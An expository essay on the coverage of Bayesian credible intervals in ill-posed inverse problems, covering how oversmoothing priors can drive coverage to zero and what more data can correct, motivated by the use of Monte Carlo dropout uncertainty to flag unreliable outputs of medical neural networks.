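# Wrong priors, credible intervals and the reliability of Monte Carlo dropout uncertainty

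## Inverse problems, credible intervals and coverage

A credible interval is a range of values to which a Bayesian statistical model assigns a stated probability, usually 95%, given the data. Scientists report such intervals for things they cannot measure directly, such as the density of tissue inside a body or the sharp original of a blurred photograph. The 95% follows from the model's assumptions, whereas coverage is how often the interval contains the true value over many repetitions of the experiment. When the assumptions are wrong, coverage can be far above or far below 95%.

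Engineers want similar error bars for neural networks, which can be confidently wrong. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) proposed Monte Carlo (MC) dropout as an approximation to Bayesian inference. It is one of the methods that need the least computation to produce error bars, and medical researchers now use it to choose which of a network's outputs a doctor should recheck. Since Bayesian intervals can fail, dropout's warnings might fail in the same way, but that argument has several steps, and its terms need to be defined first.

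### Recovering a sharp image from a blurred one

An inverse problem involves inferring causes from their effects. Embree (2025), in *Regularizing Ill-Posed Inverse Problems*, uses the deblurring of a one-dimensional image, a strip of light and dark, as a simple example. Blurring replaces the brightness at each point with an average over its neighbourhood. If we sample the strip at $n$ points, blurring becomes multiplication by a matrix, $b = Af$, where $f$ is the sharp strip and $b$ is the blurred one. The matrix $A$ is the forward operator, the known map from the unknown quantity to the noiseless measurement. A real camera also adds noise, so the data are $b$ plus small random errors, and deblurring means recovering $f$ from these data.

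Multiplying the data by the inverse of $A$, the obvious method, fails badly. In Embree's experiment with 100 points, a relative noise level of 0.1% gave a poor recovery and 1% a useless one. He then blurred a barcode sampled at 570 points, each either 0 or 1, and added no noise. Rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic alone produced recovered values more than 100 times too large. Problems in which small errors in the data become large errors in the answer are called ill-posed. Deblurring is ill-posed because blurring nearly erases fine detail, so two quite different images can look almost the same once blurred.

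A case with two unknowns shows the mechanism. The matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.05 \\ 1 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns the true values $(1, 1.25)$ into the measurements $(0.9375, 1.0625)$. Move one measurement up by 0.0125 and the other down by the same amount, and inversion returns $(1, 1)$. The second unknown is now off by 0.25, twenty times the error in either measurement. The sum of the two measurements is twice the first unknown, but their difference is only a tenth of the second, so anyone who wants the second unknown has to multiply that difference by ten, noise included.

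The usual remedy is regularisation. Instead of demanding an exact fit, one picks the $f$ that minimises

$$\|b - Af\|^2 + \lambda^2 \|f\|^2,$$

which trades fidelity to the data against the size of the answer. If $\lambda$ is too small the noise takes over again, and if it is too large the answer shrinks towards zero. In between, the method can work very well: with a very faint noise added to the barcode, two of Embree's choices of $\lambda$ recovered all 570 points correctly once he had sorted the values into black and white. The price is an assumption. Nothing in the measurements says that $f$ should be small.

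### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian methods state that assumption as a probability distribution. The prior, $p(x)$, says which images are plausible before anyone has measured anything. The likelihood, $p(y \mid x)$, gives the probability of the data $y$ for each candidate image $x$, and so contains both the forward operator and the noise. Thong, Kemajou Mbakam and Pereyra (2024), in *Do Bayesian imaging methods report trustworthy probabilities?*, use the deblurring model $y = Hx + w$, where $H$ averages each pixel over a three-by-three square and $w$ is Gaussian noise. They read the prior as the description of a population: for portraits, it says what adult faces look like to a perfect camera. Bayes' theorem combines the two ingredients into the posterior,

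$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,p(x)}{\int p(y \mid x')\,p(x')\,dx'},$$

the distribution over images once the data are in.

The link to regularisation is exact when the prior and noise are both Gaussian. *Bayesian inverse problems with Gaussian priors* (Knapik, van der Vaart and van Zanten, 2011) shows that the centre of the posterior then minimises a misfit plus a penalty, as described above, and that the prior determines the penalty. The posterior also gives a spread. A 95% credible set is a set $C(y)$ to which the posterior assigns probability 0.95, and for a single number it is usually an interval. The 95% is called its nominal level.

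In an ill-posed problem, the prior strongly affects that spread. In the two-unknown example, suppose each measurement has noise of standard deviation 0.1 and each unknown has a standard normal prior (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The posterior mean of each unknown is then a weighted average of the value estimated from the data alone and the prior mean, zero. The data get 99.5% of the weight for the first unknown but only a third for the second. A badly chosen prior would therefore barely change the first unknown's interval but could make the second's unreliable.

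### Two meanings of calibration

Intervals are calibrated when their coverage equals their nominal level, overconfident when it is lower, and conservative when it is higher. *Bayesian calibration*, a University of British Columbia course page, treats conservatism as the less serious fault, and Thong and colleagues also prefer methods that err slightly on that side. Coverage is the fraction of repeated experiments in which the interval contains the true value, so a coverage claim has to specify what changes from one repetition to the next.

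Suppose first that the truth changes. Each repetition draws a new true value $\theta$ from the prior and then data $y$ from the likelihood, and an analyst who knows both distributions computes the exact posterior. In that case 95% intervals cover 95% of the time, and the proof is short. By the definition of a credible set, $P(\theta \in C(y) \mid y) = 0.95$ for every possible $y$. Averaging over the data gives

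$$P(\theta \in C(y)) = \int P(\theta \in C(y) \mid y)\,p(y)\,dy = 0.95 \int p(y)\,dy = 0.95.$$

The blog post *Bayesian Posteriors are Calibrated by Definition* makes the same argument in terms of simulation. Drawing $\theta$ and then $y$ produces a draw from their joint distribution. Given $y$, $\theta$ is therefore a random draw from the posterior, so it falls in a 95% posterior interval 95% of the time.

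The guarantee requires the right prior, the right likelihood and exact computation. *Simulation-Based Calibration*, a chapter in the guide to Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian inference, illustrates a wrong likelihood by fitting a normal model to data from a Student-t distribution, which produces more extreme values. The posterior for the centre of the data still looked calibrated, but the posterior for their scale clearly did not, so a wrong likelihood can make the intervals for one parameter unreliable without affecting those for another. Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, point out that posteriors computed approximately do not in general have the guarantee, even when the model is correct. Their main example is variational inference, which replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions.

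Now hold the truth fixed at some value $\theta_0$ and let only the noise change. Write the coverage as

$$c(\theta_0) = P_{\theta_0}(\theta_0 \in C(y)).$$

The proof above does not say what this number is for any particular $\theta_0$. Taking the same average in the other order, over truths instead of data, gives only

$$\int c(\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta = 0.95.$$

Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004) prove this result for particle physics in *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach*. They also warn that in some problems 95% credible intervals can have zero coverage for some true values.

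How uneven $c$ can be is easy to work out in a small example that Cai and colleagues use for another purpose. The prior for $\theta$ is a standard normal, and the analyst sees one measurement $y$ equal to $\theta$ plus standard normal noise. The posterior is normal with mean $y/2$ and standard deviation 0.71, so the 95% interval is $y/2 \pm 1.39$. For a fixed truth its coverage is

$$c(\theta_0) = \Phi(2.77 - \theta_0) - \Phi(-2.77 - \theta_0),$$

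where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. That comes to 99.4% when the truth is 0 and 96.2% when it is 1. It then drops to 78% at 2, 41% at 3 and 11% at 4. Nothing is wrong with the model here. The posterior mean always sits halfway between the measurement and zero, which is good policy for typical truths and a bad one for extreme truths. Since the prior puts only about three truths in a thousand beyond 3 in either direction, their poor coverage hardly dents the average, and the surplus near zero makes up for it.

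*Bayesian Workflow* (2020) describes the same pattern, in which calibration holds on average over the prior and truths near the prior's centre usually get more coverage than the nominal level. The prior causes this unevenness. With a flat prior over the whole line, the interval would be $y \pm 1.96$, with 95% coverage at every truth. Duisters and Schmidt-Hieber (2020), in *On frequentist coverage of Bayesian credible sets*, note that this holds for any noise distribution with a single peak, but that a strong prior may yield small credible sets with low coverage. With a fixed, finite number of parameters and mild conditions on the prior, fixed-truth coverage approaches the nominal level as data accumulate. Nickl (2014), in *Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"*, explains that this can fail when the unknown is a whole function.

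The appropriate kind of coverage depends on the use. A physicist measuring a constant of nature is estimating a single unknown value. Most frequentist particle physicists therefore want enough coverage at every possible value, as Heinrich and colleagues report. A hospital scanner is used on many different patients, so average coverage over patients is the more natural measure. Thong and colleagues adopt this measure for imaging, but concede that a method can do very badly on some inputs and still score well if its errors cancel.

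If the prior is wrong and the truths come from another distribution $p^*$, but the likelihood is right, average coverage becomes $\int c(\theta)\,p^*(\theta)\,d\theta$, which is the coverage at each fixed truth averaged over $p^*$. In the small example, if the truths were all near 3, about 41% of the "95%" intervals would contain them. Thong and colleagues isolate this kind of error by artificially blurring real photographs with exactly the operator and noise that the method assumes. The likelihood is then correct, so any gap between nominal level and coverage must come from the prior or the computation.

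### From network weights to warnings

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable parameters, its weights, which training fits to a data set $D$. Ordinary training returns one value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network, as *Explainable Bayesian deep learning through input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) defines it, treats the weights $w$ as unknowns like any other: they get a prior, the training data supply a likelihood, and Bayes' theorem delivers a posterior $p(w \mid D)$. For a new input $x$ the network's answer is then a distribution over outputs,

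$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw.$$

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, describes the formula as running the network with every possible setting of the weights and weighting each result by the probability of that setting. A range that contains 95% of the resulting distribution is a 95% predictive interval. Its width reflects both epistemic uncertainty about which weights are right and aleatoric uncertainty from noise in the data. For a network of realistic size, the integral is infeasible to compute exactly, so everyone approximates it.

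MC dropout runs a trained network many times on the same input, each time with a random selection of its units switched off. The average of the outputs is used as the prediction, and their spread as a measure of its uncertainty. According to Gal and Ghahramani, training a network with dropout in effect already fits an approximation to the posterior of a probabilistic model, a deep Gaussian process, so getting the spread takes almost no extra work. They suggest that a machine that sorts letters by zip code could pass those with uncertain readings to a person.

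Medical researchers have used Monte Carlo dropout to flag unreliable results. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a brain tumour classifier that runs each MRI scan through the network 20 times and defers the least certain cases to a radiologist. In *Autonomous Uncertainty Quantification for Computational Point-of-care Sensors* (2025), a rapid test for Lyme disease runs each sample through 1,000 dropout versions of one network and labels some results "Do not use". In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026), an AI agent reading chest X-rays made confident misdiagnoses on 8.5% of unreliable findings without a dropout-based warning and on 2.7% with one. The agent benefited from a yes-or-no flag but not from raw uncertainty scores.

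The argument that the theory of credible sets should make people doubt such warnings rests on four premises.

1. Credible sets can lose coverage when the prior is wrong. Knapik and colleagues prove this for inverse problems with a fixed true function, where a prior that favours functions smoother than the truth can drive coverage to zero.
2. The posterior of a neural network is open to the same failure, because a prior over weights is also an assumption about the function the network has to learn.
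3. MC dropout approximates such a posterior closely enough to share the failure.
4. The failure matters for flagging, that is, for picking out the outputs that are likely to be wrong.

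## How a wrong prior changes coverage

Knapik and colleagues proved the first premise for unknown functions, but most of the mechanism appears even when the unknown is a single number.

### One unknown number

Suppose an analyst wants to know a number $\mu$ and can observe only

$$Y = \kappa\mu + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\,Z,$$

where $Z$ is standard normal noise. The factor $\kappa$ is the forward operator, and a small $\kappa$ means that the measurement barely responds to $\mu$. The number $n$ sets the precision: $Y$ could be the average of $n$ readings, each with noise variance 1. The prior for $\mu$ is normal with mean 0 and variance $\lambda$.

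With normal distributions, precisions (one over the variance) add. The prior contributes $1/\lambda$ and the data contribute $n\kappa^2$. Write $R = n\lambda\kappa^2$ for the ratio of the second to the first. The posterior is then normal, with mean and variance

$$m = \frac{R}{1+R}\cdot\frac{Y}{\kappa}, \qquad s = \frac{\lambda}{1+R}.$$

Here $Y/\kappa$ is the estimate from the data alone, and the posterior mean shrinks it towards zero.

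Now hold the truth at $\mu_0$ and repeat the experiment. On average the posterior mean falls short of the truth by $\mu_0/(1+R)$, which is its bias. Around that average it scatters with variance $t = \lambda R/(1+R)^2$. A line of algebra connects this scatter to the posterior variance:

$$s = t + \frac{\lambda}{(1+R)^2}.$$

The last term is the squared bias averaged over truths drawn from the prior, because such truths have mean square $\lambda$. So the posterior variance already includes an allowance for bias, but its size is right only for truths that are typical of the prior. For a fixed truth with bias $b = \mu_0/(1+R)$, the 95% interval $m \pm 1.96\sqrt{s}$ has coverage

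$$c(\mu_0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b + 1.96\sqrt{s}}{\sqrt{t}}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{b - 1.96\sqrt{s}}{\sqrt{t}}\right).$$

Take $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.25$, so that the prior has standard deviation 0.5.

| $n$ | Prior variance | Truth | Bias | Interval half-width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 99% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.20 | 0.88 | 5% |
| 100 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.46 | 1.63 | 95% |
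| 10,000 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 91% |

At $n = 100$ the data get only a fifth of the weight. If the true value is 0.5, one prior standard deviation from zero, the squared bias equals the interval's allowance for bias, and the interval almost always contains the true value. At a true value of 1.5, three prior standard deviations from zero, the squared bias is nine times the allowance, and the interval nearly always misses.

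A wider prior or more data can repair this. Widening the prior to a variance of 2.25 brings coverage back to about 95% but makes the interval nearly twice as wide. With more data, at $n = 10{,}000$, the squared bias is still nine times the allowance for it, but that allowance makes up only 4% of the posterior variance, down from 80%. Most of the variance now comes from ordinary measurement scatter, so the prior hardly matters.

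### A function as infinitely many numbers

Knapik and colleagues write the unknown function as a sum of fixed basis functions, $\mu = \sum_i \mu_i e_i$, chosen so that the forward operator multiplies each coefficient $\mu_i$ by a number $\kappa_i$. This splits the problem into infinitely many copies of the one above. Each coefficient has its own measurement $Y_i$, which equals $\kappa_i\mu_i$ plus independent normal noise of variance $1/n$.

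The worked example is the Volterra operator, which turns a function $\mu$ into its running integral $\int_0^x \mu(u)\,du$. Recovering $\mu$ therefore means differentiating a noisy record. The basis functions are cosine waves of rising frequency, and $\kappa_i = 1/((i - \tfrac12)\pi)$, so integration damps the high-frequency waves most.

Three exponents, $p$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, describe the problem. The factors $\kappa_i$ shrink like $i^{-p}$, and a larger $p$ makes the problem more ill-posed; for the Volterra operator, $p = 1$. The prior gives coefficient $i$ the variance $\lambda_i = i^{-1-2\alpha}$, so a larger $\alpha$ favours smoother functions. The truth has smoothness $\beta$ if $\sum_i i^{2\beta}\mu_{0,i}^2$ is finite, so a large $\beta$ forces the coefficients of its fine waves to shrink quickly. The prior oversmooths if $\alpha > \beta$ and undersmooths if $\alpha < \beta$.

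Each coefficient has its own ratio $R_i$, roughly $n\,i^{-1-2\alpha-2p}$. This ratio drops through 1 near

$$i \approx n^{1/(1+2\alpha+2p)}.$$

The data mostly determine the posterior for coefficients below this cutoff, while the posterior for those above it stays close to the prior. The cutoff rises with more data, so any particular coefficient is eventually well measured, as in the last row of the table. But there are always more coefficients just above the cutoff, and these resemble the rows with $n = 100$.

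What happens to those coefficients depends on how many prior standard deviations they lie from zero. If the true coefficients shrink roughly like $i^{-1/2-\beta}$, coefficient $i$ lies about $i^{\alpha-\beta}$ prior standard deviations from zero. This distance tends to zero under an undersmoothing prior but grows without limit under an oversmoothing one. With an oversmoothing prior, the coefficients that the data can newly estimate as the sample grows are therefore increasingly extreme relative to the prior.

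The simulations in the same paper use a true function with coefficients $i^{-3/2}\sin(i)$, which the paper treats as having $\beta = 1$. Under a prior with $\alpha = 1$, every coefficient lies within one prior standard deviation of zero. Under a prior with $\alpha = 5$, the second coefficient, 0.32, lies 14.5 prior standard deviations from zero, and at $n = 1{,}000$ the data get 2% of the weight in estimating it. Raising $n$ to $10^8$ fixes this estimate but not that of the fourth coefficient, which lies 194 prior standard deviations from zero and for which the data get 16% of the weight. In ten simulated data sets with $n = 1{,}000$, five for each prior, the 95% bands from the $\alpha = 1$ prior contained the true curve almost everywhere, while those from the $\alpha = 5$ prior were much too narrow.

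### The coverage theorem

For a whole function, the natural credible set is the ball of all functions within distance $r$ of the posterior mean, with $r$ chosen so that the ball has posterior probability 95%. Theorem 4.2 of Knapik and colleagues gives the coverage of this ball as $n$ tends to infinity.

- If the prior undersmooths ($\alpha < \beta$), coverage tends to 1, uniformly over all truths whose smoothness norm $\big(\sum_i i^{2\beta}\mu_{0,i}^2\big)^{1/2}$ is at most 1. The radius has the same order of magnitude as that of a ball with exactly 95% coverage.
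- If the prior matches the truth ($\alpha = \beta$), coverage tends to 1 for every fixed truth. The convergence is not uniform, however. If the truth may change with $n$ while its norm stays bounded, coverage can tend to any number from 0 up to 1.
- If the prior oversmooths ($\alpha > \beta$), there are truths of smoothness $\beta$ for which coverage tends to 0. A single fixed function can serve as the example for all $n$.

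The proof compares the radius with the largest bias possible for a truth of smoothness $\beta$ and bounded norm. For the Volterra operator and $\beta = 1$, the formulas give the following rates.

| Prior | Largest bias | Radius of the 95% ball | Coverage in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 1/2$, undersmoothing | $n^{-1/4}$ | $n^{-1/8}$ | 1 |
| $\alpha = 1$, matched | $n^{-1/5}$ | $n^{-1/5}$ | 1 for each fixed truth |
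| $\alpha = 5$, oversmoothing | $n^{-1/13}$ | $n^{-5/13}$ | 0 for some truths |

The bottom row shows how coverage can collapse while the estimate improves. When the amount of data grows by a factor of 8,192 ($2^{13}$), the largest bias halves, but the radius shrinks by a factor of 32. The posterior mean converges to the truth, but the ball shrinks around the posterior mean much faster. By Theorem 4.1 of the same paper, the posterior concentrates around the truth for every choice of $\alpha$, at the best possible rate when $\alpha = \beta$ and more slowly otherwise. A method can therefore be consistent, meaning that it eventually finds the right answer, and still give worthless error bars at every stage.

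Why does the theorem give limits of 0 and 1, and never 95%? In one dimension the posterior spreads over the whole interval. In many dimensions, squared distances are sums of many small independent terms, which average out, so nearly all the posterior mass lies close to the surface of the ball and almost none near its centre. The distance from the posterior mean to the truth is just as predictable from one repetition to the next. Its square is close to the total sampling variance plus the squared bias, whereas $r^2$ is close to the total sampling variance plus the allowance for bias. Coverage therefore comes down to comparing two sums,

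$$\sum_i \frac{\mu_{0,i}^2}{(1+R_i)^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{(1+R_i)^2},$$

the actual squared bias and the allowance. If the bias is clearly smaller, the ball almost always contains the truth. If it is clearly larger, the ball almost never does.

This comparison also shows that oversmoothing does not ruin coverage for every truth. If $\mu_0$ is the zero function, there is no bias, and the $\alpha = 5$ ball contains it with probability tending to 1. Coverage also tends to 1 for any function built from finitely many of the waves, since the data eventually determine all its coefficients. Such functions have smoothness $\beta = 1$ in the theorem's sense, because that condition sets a minimum smoothness. The theorem guarantees only that some functions meeting the condition have coverage tending to 0. The proof uses fairly ordinary ones, whose coefficients shrink steadily,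 like $i^{-1/2-\beta-\varepsilon}$ for a small positive $\varepsilon$.

Scientists more often plot a band than a ball, with a separate 95% interval for the function's value at each point. By Theorem 5.3, a prior now undersmooths only if $\alpha < \beta - \tfrac12$, because the difficulty of estimating a function at a point depends on its roughness near that point, while $\beta$ measures roughness over the whole range. Undersmoothing is less conservative for these intervals, and their coverage tends to a value strictly between 95% and 100%. But a prior that matches the truth globally, with $\alpha = \beta$, now oversmooths, and its intervals can have coverage tending to 0. In simulations at $n = 10^8$, the bands from the $\alpha = 1$ prior missed the true curve near a bump, while those from the $\alpha = \tfrac12$ prior followed it. With $\alpha = 5$, the band was so narrow that it looked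 like a single line, and it was in the wrong place at the bump. For smoother summaries, such as certain weighted averages of the function, the coverage of 95% intervals can tend to exactly 95% (a Bernstein–von Mises result).

### Cox's pessimistic result

The 2011 theorems were partly a reply to a more pessimistic result in Cox's *An Analysis of Bayesian Inference for Nonparametric Regression* (1993), which studied noisy readings of a smooth function at $n$ evenly spaced points, without blurring or integration. Cox drew the true function from the analyst's Gaussian prior and held it fixed as $n$ grew. Coverage of the 95% sets tended to exceed 95%, but with probability 1 under the prior, it fell below any given positive number at infinitely many values of $n$. Cox had hoped to show that Bayesian regions could also serve as confidence regions in large samples, but an earlier version of the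 paper, *An Analysis of Bayesian Inference for Non-Parametric Regression* (1986), calls that hope "false in about the worst possible way".

This is consistent with the guarantee that exact credible sets contain truths drawn from the prior 95% of the time. At each $n$ the average over draws is still 95%, and the dips come at different values of $n$ for different draws. For a truth drawn from the prior, the squared bias equals the allowance on average, but it fluctuates around that average as $n$ grows and the data begin to inform new coefficients. Cox shows that these fluctuations, relative to the posterior's scatter, grow in proportion to $\sqrt{\log\log n}$. They eventually exceed any fixed multiple of the scatter, but the growth is very slow, and $\log\log n$ is only about 3 at $n = 10^8$. He also explains that models with finitely many parameters avoid this problem because their bias becomes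 negligible relative to the sampling scatter.

Knapik and colleagues say that Cox found zero coverage for almost every draw from the prior. This is somewhat stronger than what he proved, since coverage recovers between dips. They write that data analysts would be right to distrust the posterior spread if this finding held in every case, but that it applies only to oversmoothing. Functions drawn from a prior with exponent $\alpha$ have every smoothness below $\alpha$ but not $\alpha$ itself, so the prior is very slightly too smooth even for its own draws. Cox had conjectured that coverage might also fail for many true functions smoother than those draws, but in the 2011 model the prior undersmooths such functions and coverage tends to 1.

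Later work limited the general warning about coverage to certain conditions. *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets* (Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten, 2015) describes the early literature as a series of negative examples, except for the encouraging simulations Grace Wahba reported in 1983.

### Rougher priors and rescaled priors

Szabó and colleagues see two drawbacks to the obvious advice of choosing a prior that is a little too rough. Such undersmoothing makes the reconstruction worse, and nobody can be sure that a prior is rougher than the truth, because the truth's smoothness is unknown. For the Volterra operator with $\beta = 1$, halving the error takes about 32 times as much data under the matched prior, 256 times as much under the rougher prior with $\alpha = \tfrac12$, and 8,192 times as much under the smoother prior with $\alpha = 5$. An analyst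 who undersmooths therefore loses some accuracy, but far less than one who oversmooths may lose.

A less drastic remedy keeps the shape of the prior and changes its scale. Knapik and colleagues multiply all the prior standard deviations by a factor $\tau_n$ that can depend on the amount of data. Scaling leaves the relative sizes of the coefficients unchanged, but a larger scale lets the data determine more of them. The best choice is

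$$\tau_n \approx n^{(\alpha-\beta)/(1+2\beta+2p)},$$

which for the $\alpha = 5$ prior in the running example is $n^{4/5}$, or about 250 at $n = 1{,}000$. The cutoff then moves from $n^{1/13}$ to $n^{1/5}$, exactly where a matched prior would put it, and the posterior concentrates at the best possible rate.

As with the matched prior, coverage at this scale tends to 1 for each fixed truth but can be poor if the truth varies with $n$. If the scale grows somewhat faster, coverage tends to 1 uniformly. Rescaling can make a smooth prior arbitrarily rough, but it can make a rough prior behave like a smoother one only up to $\beta = 1+2\alpha+2p$.

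The formula for $\tau_n$ contains $\beta$, so the second drawback returns. Adaptive priors estimate the smoothness from the data, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

### The heat equation and other measurements

Heat flow damps fine waves much more strongly than integration does. *Bayesian recovery of the initial condition for the heat equation* (Knapik, van der Vaart and van Zanten, 2013) studies how to recover the temperature along a rod at time 0 from noisy measurements at a later time $T$. Wave $i$ decays by the factor $\kappa_i = e^{-i^2\pi^2 T}$. With $T = 0.1$, as in the simulations, the first four factors are about 0.37, 0.02, 0.00014 and 0.00000014. At $n = 10^4$ the data carry useful information about two coefficients, and ten thousand times as much data adds one more. Mathematicians call such problems severely ill-posed. The best possible error shrinks only like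 $(\log n)^{-\beta/2}$, so for $\beta = 2$, halving the error means squaring $n$.

The coverage results follow the same pattern as before but are worse in two ways. Undersmoothing still drives coverage to 1, but the ball is now too large by a factor that grows without limit, so its radius no longer gives even a rough idea of the actual error. Oversmoothing becomes tempting, because any prior at least as smooth as the truth reaches the best possible rate. The paper also considers exponential priors, with variances $\lambda_i = e^{-\alpha i^2}$. These reach the best rate for every $\beta$ without tuning, which makes them a reasonable choice for anyone who judges methods only by the accuracy of their reconstructions.

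Exponential priors give the worst credible sets. Their coverage tends to 0 for every truth whose coefficients stay above a constant multiple of $e^{-ci^2/2}$ for some $c < \alpha$, which is a very large class of functions. The earlier result was much weaker because it concerned only some truths. An example from the paper's simulations shows why coverage fails. The true initial temperature is $4x(x-1)(8x-5)$, and its fourth coefficient has absolute value 0.137. An exponential prior with $\alpha = 1$ gives that coefficient a standard deviation of 0.0003, so the true value lies about 400 prior standard deviations from zero. Even at $n = 10^8$ the data contain next to no information about this coefficient, so its posterior is almost the same as its prior. Under the rougher prior with variances $i^{-3}$, the true value is only 1.1 prior standard deviations from zero. In the simulations at $n =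 10^4$, the bands from this rougher prior were wide and contained nearly the whole curve in almost every run, while those from both exponential priors were overconfident.

All these theorems make the idealised assumption that the analyst observes the entire output function, with noise. *Bayesian inverse problems with partial observations* (Gugushvili, van der Vaart and Yan, 2018) replaces this with readings at $n$ evenly spaced points and puts a prior on only the first $n-1$ coefficients. The three cases gave the same results as before, for both mild and severe ill-posedness. The mild case needs one extra condition, $\beta + p > \tfrac12$, which ensures that the measured function is smooth enough for readings at separate points to represent it. In simulations with 1,000 to 100,000 readings, the gaps between points made no noticeable difference.

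Credible sets can also have good coverage in nonlinear problems, such as estimating a material's conductivity at each point from measurements of a field inside it. *Frequentist Coverage of Bayes Posteriors in Nonlinear Inverse Problems with Gaussian Priors* (2024) proves that credible sets for such problems are conservative in the limit, and sometimes exact, under suitable smoothness and compatibility conditions. These conditions matter because, as in the linear case, nothing limits the bias without some assumption about the truth.

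### Why the width gives no warning

An analyst who suspects the prior might hope that the interval would widen when the data disagree with it. In this model it cannot. The posterior variance of each coefficient is

$$s_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{1 + n\lambda_i\kappa_i^2},$$

and $Y_i$ does not appear in it. The data move the centre of the posterior and leave its spread alone. In the one-number example at $n = 100$, the analyst reports a half-width of 0.88 whether the measurement is 0.1 or 100. An analyst who repeated the experiment on a thousand different truths would get a thousand intervals of identical width, and sorting them by width would not separate the truths near 0.5 from those near 1.5.

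Interval widths differ between coefficients, and between positions along a curve, because $\kappa_i$ and $\lambda_i$ differ. These differences depend on the experiment and the prior, both of which the analyst fixed before seeing any data. They can be misleading where the data are uninformative, because $s_i$ is then almost equal to $\lambda_i$, and a very smooth prior produces its narrowest intervals for the fine detail that nobody has measured.

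The radius is independent of the data only when the prior is Gaussian, the forward operator is linear, and the noise is Gaussian with known size. For instance, when the analyst estimates the prior's smoothness or scale from the data, as Szabó and colleagues do, the radius depends on that estimate.

The analyst can still detect a bad prior by comparing the data with the model's prediction. Before the experiment, the model predicts that $Y$ will be normal with mean 0 and variance $\kappa^2\lambda + 1/n$, so a surprisingly large observed value is evidence against the prior. In the one-number example with a truth of 1.5, a test of this kind at the 5% level rejects the prior only about a quarter of the time at $n = 100$, when coverage is 5%. At $n = 10{,}000$ it rejects the prior almost every time, but by then coverage has recovered to 91%. The test is weak where the prior does the most damage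 because both problems arise from a measurement that barely responds to the unknown.

A wrong prior is harder to detect when the noise level is unknown. *When Noise Estimation Hides Basis Misspecification in Repeated Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) studies priors that allow only a limited set of basis functions. If the truth contains structure outside that set, estimating the noise level along with everything else gives too large a value, because the estimate absorbs the structure that the prior cannot represent. The inflated noise then accounts for the misfit, so checks that compare the model's predictions with the observations no longer detect it.

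## What more data can and cannot correct

In the one-number example of the previous section, the coverage of a 95% interval rose from 5% at $n = 100$ to 91% at $n = 10{,}000$. It reaches 94.6% at $n = 100{,}000$ and 95.0% at a million. Under an oversmoothing prior on a whole function, however, coverage can fall to zero as the data accumulate. Some errors in the likelihood get worse with every new measurement.

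### When the prior stops mattering

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem explains the recovery. Suppose the unknown $\theta$ consists of a fixed, finite number of parameters, the likelihood is correct and varies smoothly with $\theta$, and the prior has a positive, continuous density around the true value $\theta_0$. After $n$ independent observations, the posterior is then close to the normal distribution

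$$N\!\left(\hat\theta_n,\; \frac{1}{n}\,I^{-1}\right),$$

where $\hat\theta_n$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed data most probable, and $I$ is the Fisher information, which measures how much one observation reveals about $\theta$. "Close" refers to total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. This distance tends to zero as $n$ grows.

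The prior does not appear in the formula. In repeated experiments $\hat\theta_n$ also scatters around $\theta_0$ with variance $I^{-1}/n$, so in the limit a 95% credible set is a 95% confidence set. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, trace such results to Laplace in 1820.

The prior matters less as $n$ grows because the bias shrinks like $1/n$, while the width of the interval shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$. How quickly this happens depends on the forward operator. In the one-number example with $\kappa = 0.1$, 10,000 measurements give only as much information as 100 direct ones.

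More data cannot correct a prior that gives the true value no probability. If an analyst's prior rules out all values above 1 and the truth is 1.5, the posterior concentrates just below 1 as more data arrive.

### Averages of an unknown function

The theorem does not extend to a whole function, because there are always further coefficients that the data have only begun to inform. It can still hold for a single summary of the function, such as a weighted average

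$$\int_0^1 w(x)\,\mu(x)\,dx = \sum_i w_i\mu_i,$$

where $w_i$ are the coefficients of the weight function $w$. An estimate of this average from the data alone has variance $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i^2/\kappa_i^2$. If the sum is finite, the average behaves like an ordinary single parameter. Theorem 5.4 of Knapik and colleagues then gives 95% intervals whose coverage tends to exactly 95%, provided the prior is not too smooth.

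For the Volterra operator, where the analyst sees a noisy version of the running integral $M(x) = \int_0^x \mu(u)\,du$, integration by parts shows which averages qualify. If $w$ has no jumps and reaches zero at $x = 1$, then

$$\int_0^1 w(x)\,\mu(x)\,dx = -\int_0^1 w'(x)\,M(x)\,dx.$$

The average of the unknown function is therefore also an average of the observed one, with different weights, and averaging suppresses noise. This works for a tent-shaped $w$ but not for the plain average over a stretch of the curve, because $w$ then jumps at both ends and the analyst would need $M$ at two exact points, where no averaging reduces the noise. The value of $\mu$ at one point is harder still to estimate, because it is the slope of $M$ there. Its coefficients $w_i = \sqrt2\cos((i-\tfrac12)\pi x)$ do not shrink as $i$ grows, and the sum in the variance diverges.

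For such point values, the coefficients near the cutoff always contribute a fixed share of the posterior variance. The allowance for bias therefore never becomes negligible, so pointwise intervals stay conservative even under an undersmoothing prior.

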